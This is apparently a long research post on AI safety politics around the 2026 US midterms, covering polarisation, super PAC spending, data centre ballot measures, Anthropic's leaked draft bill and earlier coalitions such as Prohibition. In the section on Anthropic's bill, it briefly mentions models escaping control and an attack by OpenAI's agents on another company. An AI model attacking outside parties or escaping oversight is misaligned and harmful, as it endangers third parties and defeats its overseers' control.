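Until at least January 2029, no AI safety bill can become federal law without Republican help. Democrats will be four senators short of overcoming a filibuster, and President Trump can veto any bill they pass. Many safety advocates therefore fear partisan polarisation, in which people take their view of an issue from their party. If disliking AI becomes a Democratic position, Republicans may oppose rules for advanced AI simply because Democrats want them, and an alliance with left-wing populists could speed up this polarisation.

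### The climate precedent

American opinion on climate change split like this within about twenty years. In the late 1990s, a little under half of Republicans and about the same share of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, roughly four in ten Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said so. By 2018, about a third of Republicans and more than four-fifths of Democrats did. Most of the gap opened because Democrats became more worried, while Republicans became somewhat less so.

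Polarisation didn't stop climate legislation altogether. In 2022 Democrats passed a large package of clean-energy subsidies without any Republican votes, but three years later Republicans repealed much of it, also on their own. Both parties got around the filibuster with budget bills, but rules about testing AI models have too little to do with the budget to pass that way. AI safety could therefore lose more from polarisation than climate policy did.

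In 2024, when Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate, the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter argued that AI safety should stay bipartisan. Vance's views were one reason this still seemed possible. He had accused big technology companies of overstating AI's risks to justify rules that would stifle competition, but he had also praised Lina Khan, President Biden's competition regulator, for her antitrust work.

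### The case for taking a side

Some effective altruists think the AI safety movement has no control over whether its cause becomes partisan. They argue that a technology affecting almost every part of life can't stay out of party politics, however carefully safety advocates choose their words. They expect opposition to AI to settle on the left, because AI's promoters have sided with the right and people on the left already distrust big business and like regulation. If the safety movement doesn't accept this, they expect a separate left-wing movement to form.

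The industry's donations support this view. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, with most of both sums going to Republicans. In March, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier had argued that a political divide over AI already existed and that too few leaders were taking a strong stand. Their article, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), said Trump sided with the industry in his order against state AI laws. An opinion article in Common Dreams went further and urged Democrats to put their money, message and midterm strategy into the fight over AI.

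But the same premise can support the opposite strategy. If the left will oppose AI whatever happens, safety advocates add little by joining it and might do more good by finding allies on the right. People in the same debate pointed out that technology leaders don't control the right, as their quarrel with Trump's base over skilled-worker visas had shown. Others thought Republicans had tied AI so closely to beating China that the link would be hard to break.

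### Where the voters are

In 2023, three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans told pollsters that AI could eventually threaten the human race. The parties differ more on data centres, although majorities of both oppose them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed construction in their own communities. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about half the climate gap in 2018. Concern about AI's effects on the environment also crosses party lines, according to a September AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

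Local votes on data centres in November are stronger evidence than these polls. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Sunbury banned large data centres with 79% of the vote and that Perry approved restrictions with 87%. Jon Husted, the Republican candidate for the Senate, won 45% statewide. If a town split the same way in that race, and everyone who voted against Husted also voted for restrictions, that would make only 55%. A result of 79% would need the other 24 points from Husted's voters, which is more than half of them, and a result of 87% would need about 70% of them. Whatever these limits do for safety, one party's voters could not have produced these margins alone.

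News reports disagree about how many such votes there were, partly because results came in slowly. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) listed 38 measures for the year, four of which voters had already decided. Two days after the election, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41, all but one of which went against the industry. Later, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counted 47, with 44 against data centres, one in favour and two still undecided. The one in favour was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

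The counts also differ in whether they tally measures or communities. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* gives 21 measures for Ohio, while WOWO gives 18 communities. Both can be right, because Wilmington voted separately on four plots of land. The industry lost about 98% of the decided measures in both the early and later national counts. However, nine of the 38 measures on Byrne's list were only advisory, so some of these defeats changed no law.

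Party leaders are further apart than their voters. Trump said that communities rejecting data centres would become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). This is a reason to worry, since many political scientists think that voters took their views on climate from their parties' leaders. But many Republican candidates backed away from unrestricted construction as the election approached, so Trump had not yet brought his own party into line.

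### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI took place within one party, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The industry's network, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. Public First, the network that gets much of its money from Anthropic (a company with its own interests in regulation), spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune puts the two sides' total spending at $27 million, and allied groups probably spent the rest.

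Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, but Leading the Future gained very little from his defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a data centre moratorium. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article reposted by Encode AI. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The $15 million presumably also helped Bores.

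No leading candidate in this primary opposed AI regulation, which fits the prediction that support for regulation is becoming normal among Democrats. The industry also lost some Democratic support because of the race. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI staff, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October. If the industry's remaining donors are nearly all Republicans, the parties could move further apart on AI without the safety movement doing anything.

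### Supporting friends or attacking enemies

The groups that wanted stricter rules tried two approaches in November. Public First supported candidates in both parties, through a separate committee for each. Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates with ties to AI money. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage says the populists want to make AI money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, so a partisan divide would be a success for them.

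| Group | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Supports safety candidates in both parties | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacks candidates tied to AI money | All 5 general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Attacks candidates tied to AI money | All 6 targets lost |
| Leading the Future | Supports candidates friendly to the industry in both parties | At least 41 of 48 won, but none of the 3 in competitive general-election races it entered |

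The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. These losses don't show that helping Republicans is a waste of money, because in a Democratic wave a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whatever he thought about AI. Comparing these Republicans' vote shares with those of other Republicans in similar seats would be a better test, but even that would be unreliable with only a handful of candidates.

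The industry had a similar problem in the only close race where it spent heavily. Leading the Future and a related group supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's overall record looks good because most of its other candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry also backed mostly safe candidates. Its main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

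Some of this money crossed party lines. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary. Moskowitz won. A voter who followed the safety network's advice would have voted Republican. That would be very unlikely if AI safety were already as partisan as climate change.

### How much did they spend?

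Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from Federal Election Commission filings up to 6 November and covers only independent spending for or against candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing Molly White's tracker. White's own article is consistent with this figure. It puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and crypto spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

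The groups' own figures are higher. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Bloomberg puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. The total is at least $117 million, not counting the populist groups.

State elections probably explain part of the difference. AI super PACs were already spending heavily on them by August, and Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). A group's own total may also include money it passes to others, such as the $3 million that Public First transferred to a committee supporting Wiener (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Filings lag behind spending too. Gage found $3.2 million for Graham in the federal records when press reports already gave $4.8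 million, and final filings were not due until 3 December.

How far the safety side seems to lead in spending depends on which totals are used. According to the federal filings, safety and populist groups together spent about 60% more than the industry. By the larger figures, Public First spent only about 17% more than Leading the Future.

### Eleven out of eleven

The populists' eleven wins out of eleven involved defeating only ten people, because both groups count Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and the groups could choose opponents who already looked weak.

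If each of the nine Republicans had the same chance *p* of losing without help from the populists, and the races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be *p*⁹.

| Chance that each would lose anyway | Chance that all nine would lose |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |

A national swing towards Democrats hurts every Republican at once, so the races were not independent, and a clean sweep was more likely than in the table. Suppose a Democratic wave and an ordinary election were equally likely, and each Republican had a 95% chance of losing in a wave and a 65% chance otherwise. Each Republican's overall chance of losing would be 80%, as in the table's second row, but the chance that all nine lose would be (0.95⁹ + 0.65⁹) / 2, or about 33%, instead of 13%. Since a wave did happen, the better figure is 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

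These percentages are invented, and the attacks may still have moved some votes. Sherrod Brown, who defeated Husted, made data centres central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". But he also had the advantages of being a former senator and running against the party in power during a period of economic discontent. Jimmy Gomez of California was the only Democrat among the ten, but Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who beat him, so we can't tell whether voters cared about his ties to AI money or simply preferred her.

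### What the exit polls measured

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports another exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, published that result.

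Other evidence suggests that AI matters less to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities, but in its wider analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy and the cost of living. AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, according to The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026).

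The Blaze article also cites a finding by Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support data centre bans. Those candidates may have run in friendlier states, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas despite calling for an immediate moratorium. The survey in Talking Points Memo found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. That could mean the issue won votes, or that people who had already decided to vote Democratic adopted the party's view of data centres.

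We can't tell from these results how many people voted because of catastrophic risk. A voter worried about her electricity bill and one worried about extinction could both call "AI and data centres" a major factor. In the evidence we have, worry about bills is much more common than worry about extinction. When the survey researchers asked people to say in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI or the industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use.

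### Republicans still have to vote for it

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He is right about the 60 votes, though he has an interest in making his opponents feel outnumbered. Partisanship would hurt the safety movement much less in California or New York, where Democrats can pass laws without Republican help, or when the goal is to stop Congress from passing a broad ban on state AI laws.

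Some Republicans have supported AI rules against the White House's wishes without losing their seats. Doug Fiefia won a state senate race in Utah after refusing to drop his AI transparency bill, and Donalds backed state AI rules even though the industry had helped him. The midterms may make others more willing to support such rules. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it.

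These Republicans need different things from the safety movement depending on whether they can avoid the attacks. A Republican can make an attack by Guardrails Alliance less likely by refusing the industry's backing, and the attack on Gomez gives Democrats reason to refuse it too. Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans, and a Republican who expects that to continue whatever he does gains nothing by changing his position.

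The movement could work with populists on local ballot measures without choosing a party, since voters from both parties passed them. Joining a campaign to defeat Republicans would mean choosing one, and passing a safety law will require votes from the Republican senators who keep their seats. Of the three groups, only Public First offered to help a Republican who supported such a law.

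## Should safety advocates bargain with AI companies instead?

Republican senators might find a safety law easier to support if the AI industry wanted it too. To get such a law, Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed in autumn 2025 that safety advocates leave the wider anti-AI coalition and accept federal preemption of state AI laws. In return, Congress would pass federal rules for the most capable systems.

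### The bargain proposed in 2025

The proposal depended on a prediction that safety advocates would get worse terms the longer they waited. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, editor Shakeel Hashim summarises the reasoning that, as more voters came to care about AI, worries about children and jobs would overwhelm worries about advanced systems, and the industry's new super PACs would weaken the safety movement further.

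A week after endorsing the deal, Leicht published a second essay arguing that the Tech Right needed the deal too. The Tech Right gave President Trump talent, business connections and campaign money, but it brought him hardly any voters, since software engineers are few and mostly live in California. It could win on obscure issues that no larger group cared about, but AI would not stay obscure for long. Fighting the safety movement would use up money and attention that the Tech Right needed for its quarrels with other Republicans.

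Leicht also warned safety advocates against trying to drive the Tech Right out of government. He expected populists who understood the technology poorly to replace it, and feared they would push AI development into secrecy. He also saw a tactical advantage in leaving it there, because outsiders could play a White House that favoured the industry against the many Republicans in Congress who didn't.

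Hashim thought the deal was a terrible idea. Supporters of the state-law moratorium hadn't found even 50 votes in the Senate, and the next attempt would probably need 60. Democrats would demand exceptions for more than child safety, and each exception would probably lose some Republican votes. He also thought the super PACs were less dangerous than they looked. People feared them because of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, but there was little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections.

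He also objected that deserting the coalition would seem to prove that safety advocates were conniving and allied with the industry, and that future partners would remember it. Advocates would need those partners even more if other issues were going to draw attention away from catastrophic risk, as Leicht expected. Hashim suggested a smaller trade, in which Congress would pass rules on advanced AI and preempt only state laws on the same subjects.

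### What the next year showed

Hashim was right about the votes. The closest thing to the proposed bargain was the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the most serious safety bill so far. It would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year and made leading developers hire licensed auditors. The auditors would have judged both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it was following its own plan. Safety groups opposed the draft, but their opposition probably didn't decide the outcome. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

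Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which overrides state laws on advanced AI but leaves child-safety laws alone. This is close to the smaller trade Hashim had suggested, but it had not become law by the end of November either. So the shortage of votes was a problem for any bargain, including his.

He was also mostly right about the super PACs. Leading the Future lost the competitive general-election races it entered, and Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a report that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Leicht had also expected trouble, arguing in his second essay that politicians gave in to Fairshake because few voters cared about crypto, whereas defying the AI industry might win votes. He feared a fight that would use up both sides' money for nothing. The primary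 that Alex Bores lost in New York fits that description, and Leicht later argued that such spending had also scared candidates away from discussing AI.

Leicht's main prediction, that safety advocates would get worse terms by waiting, has so far been wrong. The 2025 moratorium on state laws offered them almost nothing in return for preemption. By June 2026 they could consider a draft with compulsory audits, and OpenAI had accepted compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models, though it didn't want the evaluators to be able to block a release. Hacking incidents that summer then drew attention to catastrophic risk rather than away from it. Nobody could have counted on that when Leicht made his prediction, and waiting a year is risky if dangerous systems are close. But it's hard to say that safety advocates wasted the year, because an earlier deal didn't have enough votes to pass.

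The populist takeover that Leicht feared hasn't happened either. In June 2026 Trump signed his order on voluntary testing over the resistance of David Sacks, the Tech Right's leading figure in the administration. The chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director had revived the order. Leicht had conceded in a footnote that a security scare might lead national security officials to take over AI policy, but said nobody could plan for that.

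Hashim's warning about reputation remains untested, because the main safety groups stayed with their partners.

### Anthropic's money

Safety advocates can also work with a single company without making a deal with the whole industry. Anthropic has given them the most money. It donated $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The total equals a little under two-thirds of what the Public First network says it spent on the midterms.

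Anthropic said the donations could pay only for public education and policy work, not for influencing elections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). That restriction matters less than it seems to, because an organisation whose educational work is already paid for can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns. Those donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who personally gave $1 million to a linked super PAC, and several employees, who gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

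This money makes the safety movement less dependent on populists but more dependent on a company it wants the government to regulate. A funder can influence a recipient without giving orders, because the recipient can guess what would annoy it. One encouraging sign is that Bores, whose campaign Public First had supported, publicly criticised Anthropic when the company's own bill leaked.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

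On 16 October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill has much in common with the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says it has better provisions than the Act on company security, models that break containment and AI systems that do AI research, but is weaker on enforcement.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
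|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate models? | Licensed evaluators who meet set standards | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Can officials update the rules? | Yes, with strong powers | Hardly at all |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The government has an emergency shutdown power | Only a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What happens to state laws on advanced AI? | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

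Companies would choose and pay their evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the judge could stop a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through cyberattacks, biological weapons or escape from control. As Zvi notes, this summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on another company did not cause harm on that scale. Nathan Calvin of Encode was "viscerally angry" that the judge had to consider the harm of blocking a model but was not told to consider the harm of leaving it in use.

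Anthropic had reasons to fear an official who could single-handedly shut down a model. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. But fear of Trump doesn't explain the whole draft, because a judge can protect a company from abuse without self-certified evaluators.

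Anthropic promised changes within four days, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the damage threshold came from California law and that the company would reconsider it. He also said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. The quick response suggests that safety advocates have some power over Anthropic, which relies on them for its reputation as the careful company. They would have much less over a company that didn't want their approval.

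A company's support for a state law is also worth less if the company later helps to override that law. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed California's AI laws of September 2026. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which was circulating that autumn, would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, auditing companies and reporting incidents. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so it hadn't formally broken its word, though it was an open question whether its own bill counted as strong.

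Voluntary agreements are weaker still. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in October that six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. Anthropic's safety policy gives reason to doubt that companies will keep such commitments. In February 2026, the company removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

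### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both came to support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal shops closed for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. A politician could privately take the bootleggers' money while repeating the Baptists' arguments in public.

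The theory helps explain why some regulations pass and why they may disappoint the people who campaigned for them. The bootleggers wanted the shops closed, but they did not want the police to stop illegal sales, even though that would have done more to reduce drinking. Campaigners who care only about getting a law passed may not notice that the profiteers have chosen which parts of it work.

In AI policy, safety advocates are the Baptists, who support regulation on principle, and the leading companies could be the bootleggers, who would profit from it. Steve Bannon was describing this kind of alliance when he said that the companies wanted "a moat, a cartel", and so was David Sacks when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". They agree on little else about AI, since Bannon wants to restrain the companies and Sacks wants to free most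 of them from regulation.

Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. But the main safety bills have tried to avoid this. Under California's SB 1047, for example, a small company would have paid nothing until it tried to train a model costing more than about $100 million, though the law could still have discouraged it from trying.

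Anthropic's draft looks more like self-protection than an attempt to form a cartel. A company trying to keep competitors out would want licences that only the largest companies could obtain. The draft's self-certified evaluators would be cheap for everyone, and its limits on the Commerce Department would protect Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced and no company wrote, could help incumbents more in one respect, because during its pause they could keep selling the advanced models they had already released, while a new company couldn't release its first.

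Anthropic's warnings may still be sincere. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. So the company seems to employ both Baptists, who want regulation on principle, and bootleggers, who would profit from it, which makes its promises harder to judge. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that a company can talk about safety to one audience and about outpacing its rivals to investors. Under Yandle's theory, advocates can avoid arguing about motives by checking whether a company still supports the clauses that would cost it money.

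### Would leaving the populists earn goodwill?

Part of the case for a bargain is that the Tech Right might treat safety advocates better if they kept away from people who hate technology. Leicht's own observations make this doubtful. He noticed in 2025 that Sacks attacked effective altruists and safety advocates more than he attacked populists, although the safety advocates were friendlier to technology. Leicht blamed old quarrels in Silicon Valley and some of the movement's mistakes, but he also thought people underrated a simpler reason, that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP". Sacks could insult them without offending a Republican senator, whereas dismissing fears about jobs or children's mental health would have offended several.

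If this is right, leaving the populists would make safety advocates even less risky to attack. Leicht instead concluded that both sides should stop fighting, though he conceded that safety advocates couldn't be expected to hold back while the attacks continued.

Sacks's later attack on Humans First supports Leicht's explanation, since he criticised the group's links to safety funders and not the MAGA voters it claimed to represent. Anthropic's experience also supports it. The company builds and sells advanced AI, but being in favour of technology didn't protect it from a conflict with the administration that lasted for much of 2026. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) describes a new front that Trump's allies opened in September against the company and against safety advocates linked to effective altruism. Anthropic's political donations and the government's security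 concerns were also involved, so we can't attribute the whole conflict to its views on safety.

Hostile journalists also give little weight to the difference between people who want Anthropic to win and people who want everyone to stop. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* distinguishes the two groups but accuses both of wanting to take power away from ordinary people.

Some officials are more open to persuasion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in 2025 that many safety organisations had smart people doing good technical work, including friends of his, but lacked humility and a range of political views. Someone like him might listen more to an organisation that stayed out of populist campaigns and hired more conservatives. That would help it negotiate a bill's text, but wouldn't supply the votes to pass it.

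### Stop every developer, or help the careful ones lead?

By November 2026 safety advocates openly disagreed about what they wanted from the companies. Some wanted every developer to stop, while others wanted to keep the most responsible developers ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that the leading companies all preferred to talk about "pacing". OpenAI had paused some of its work, and both it and Anthropic had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping.

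Scott Alexander supports a global pause but doubts there will be one. He wrote the best-known case against asking careful companies to stop on their own, a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters also want employees who worry about alignment to resign, even if they work on safety. Alexander fears that this would damage the fallback plan, in which careful companies use a lead to make AI safe.

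Zvi agrees that ruining the fallback plan would be a mistake, but he expects resignations and public warnings, in moderation, to help both plans. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objects to the fallback itself. Alexander thinks a really good version of it would have a better than 90% chance of working, but Habryka finds it wild to expect one side to solve alignment during a lead of 6 to 12 months.

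A simple formula shows why this disagreement matters so much. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that humanity survives with one, and *q* the chance that it survives without one. The overall chance of survival is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose a campaign for everyone to stop would raise *p* from 10% to 15%, and that *a* is 95%. Someone who puts *q* at 75% should support the campaign only if it would lower *q* by less than about 1.2 percentage points. Someone who puts *q* at 10% could accept a drop of up to 5 points. These figures are invented, although Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. People who agree about politics can therefore disagree about whether to denounce Anthropic because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

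On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic". In it, the Center declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of trying to accumulate power in the name of the greater good. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center also accused the company of trying to weaken safety bills in California and New York while supporting regulation in public. The signatories included Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to stop the AI race, but also Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and some people who want AI to advance faster. Like the opponents of the state-law moratorium, they objected to the same thing but disagreed about what should replace it.

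The right allies depend on the aim. Helping careful developers lead depends mainly on their executives, their researchers and the officials who test their models. Populists would be poor partners because this strategy leaves a few rich people in charge of AI, which is what populists most object to. The strategy also requires advocates to decide which company deserves their help, and to be able to withdraw it if the company changes.

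Stopping every developer requires laws, and eventually an agreement between governments. Anthropic itself said in June that a real pause would need companies in several countries to stop together under verifiable rules, according to TRT World. Advocates would need engineers who can work out how to verify compliance, and enough voters to make politicians act against the companies' wishes. In the United States, those voters would include many populists. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that newly elected officials who favour a pause tend to come from the Democratic Party's progressive wing, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan. Those officials would still need Republican votes.

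Some laws would serve both aims. A law requiring independent experts to evaluate every company's models before internal use would give careful companies less to fear from reckless rivals, and it would help governments learn how to check whether a company had stopped development. Safety advocates could seek support for such a law from both Anthropic and populists, but they would find it much harder to persuade the same populists that Anthropic should win the AI race.

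## How did earlier coalitions of unlikely allies fare?

People who had very different motives and agreed on little else campaigned for American prohibition, the nuclear freeze, Europe's rules on genetically modified crops, a ban on human cloning and the First Step Act on prisons. In each case we can ask who joined, what they demanded, what became law and whether the founders' aim survived. Political scientists have also compared large numbers of lobbying coalitions, which gives a less detailed but more systematic answer.

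### Prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, wanted to end the sale of alcohol and took no position on other subjects. It belonged to no party and worked through the churches, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. It would support any politician who voted against alcohol, even if he drank at home.

People supported Prohibition for reasons that had little in common. Paste's *How Progressives, Racists, Xenophobes and Suffragists Teamed up to Give America Prohibition* lists all four groups among the supporters. Many progressives blamed saloons for poverty and corrupt city politics, while other supporters disliked the immigrants who drank in them. The historian Lisa McGirr discusses the anti-immigrant roots of Prohibition in Carnegie Council's *The Crack-Up* (2019). The Progressive Party was itself an alliance of urban and rural supporters. The Fortnightly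 Review's *Putting together the dry coalition* (2010) says that 17 of the party's 20 members of Congress voted for national prohibition in 1914, in an early attempt that fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

The League had announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment only the year before. The states completed ratification in January 1919.

The Ku Klux Klan, which critics of the Anti-Saloon League usually mention, can't have done much to win the Prohibition amendment, because it did not become a mass organisation until the early 1920s. It played a larger part in enforcement. In Herrin, Illinois, for example, the Klan used the new law to pursue its campaign against Catholics, Jews and immigrants, according to the Newberry Library.

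Historians disagree about how closely the League and the Klan worked together. The blog AmericanStudier (2023) calls them allies throughout the 1920s, and cites research by Howard Ball on Birmingham, Alabama, where a journalist wrote that it was hard to tell where the League ended and the Klan began. *Hoodwinked* (Pegram, 2008) finds informal ties between some League officials and local Klans, and some tolerance of pro-Klan views among the League's leaders, but no extensive or lasting cooperation. Pegram drew heavily on the League's own correspondence, which is better evidence about the whole country than a remark about one state. Both accounts could be right, since Alabama may have been one of the places where ties were closest.

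Pegram argues that the government enforced prohibition badly, which pushed some League officials towards people who would enforce it themselves. So a movement can become more dependent on extreme allies after it wins. The League was also short of money by then. Its receipts fell by more than $10,000 a month between 1923 and 1924, perhaps because donors thought the fight was over.

Prohibition lasted nearly 14 years, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry*. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress then set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which surprised supporters who had expected to keep their beer. Another coalition of unlikely allies campaigned for repeal: rich businessmen who hoped alcohol taxes would replace income taxes, unions whose members wanted beer, and women who thought the law had made crime worse.

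No one took over the Anti-Saloon League's agenda, and it demanded prohibition from beginning to end. If it made a mistake, it was winning a stricter law than the public would tolerate for long.

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a closer precedent for an AI pause, because it began with experts who feared a global catastrophe. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, published a four-page proposal for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that a Quaker organisation had already proposed that the United States freeze its weapons alone.

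Ordinary voters could understand the proposal for a nuclear freeze, and in November 1980 it was on the ballot in part of western Massachusetts. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried. Doctors, scientists, environmental groups, Catholic bishops and the evangelist Billy Graham later joined the campaign. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to support it. That autumn nine states voted on a freeze and eight approved it, including California, where it passed by 52% to 48%.

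The campaign's money caused resentment. Harold Willens, who financed much of the California campaign, made the decisions in Los Angeles and expected activists elsewhere to follow them. He worried about being captive to a "silly fringe group". The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist complained that this had done nothing to build networks that could quickly produce a hundred letters to Congress. The AI safety movement could easily have the same argument, since it also has plenty of money but relatively few members.

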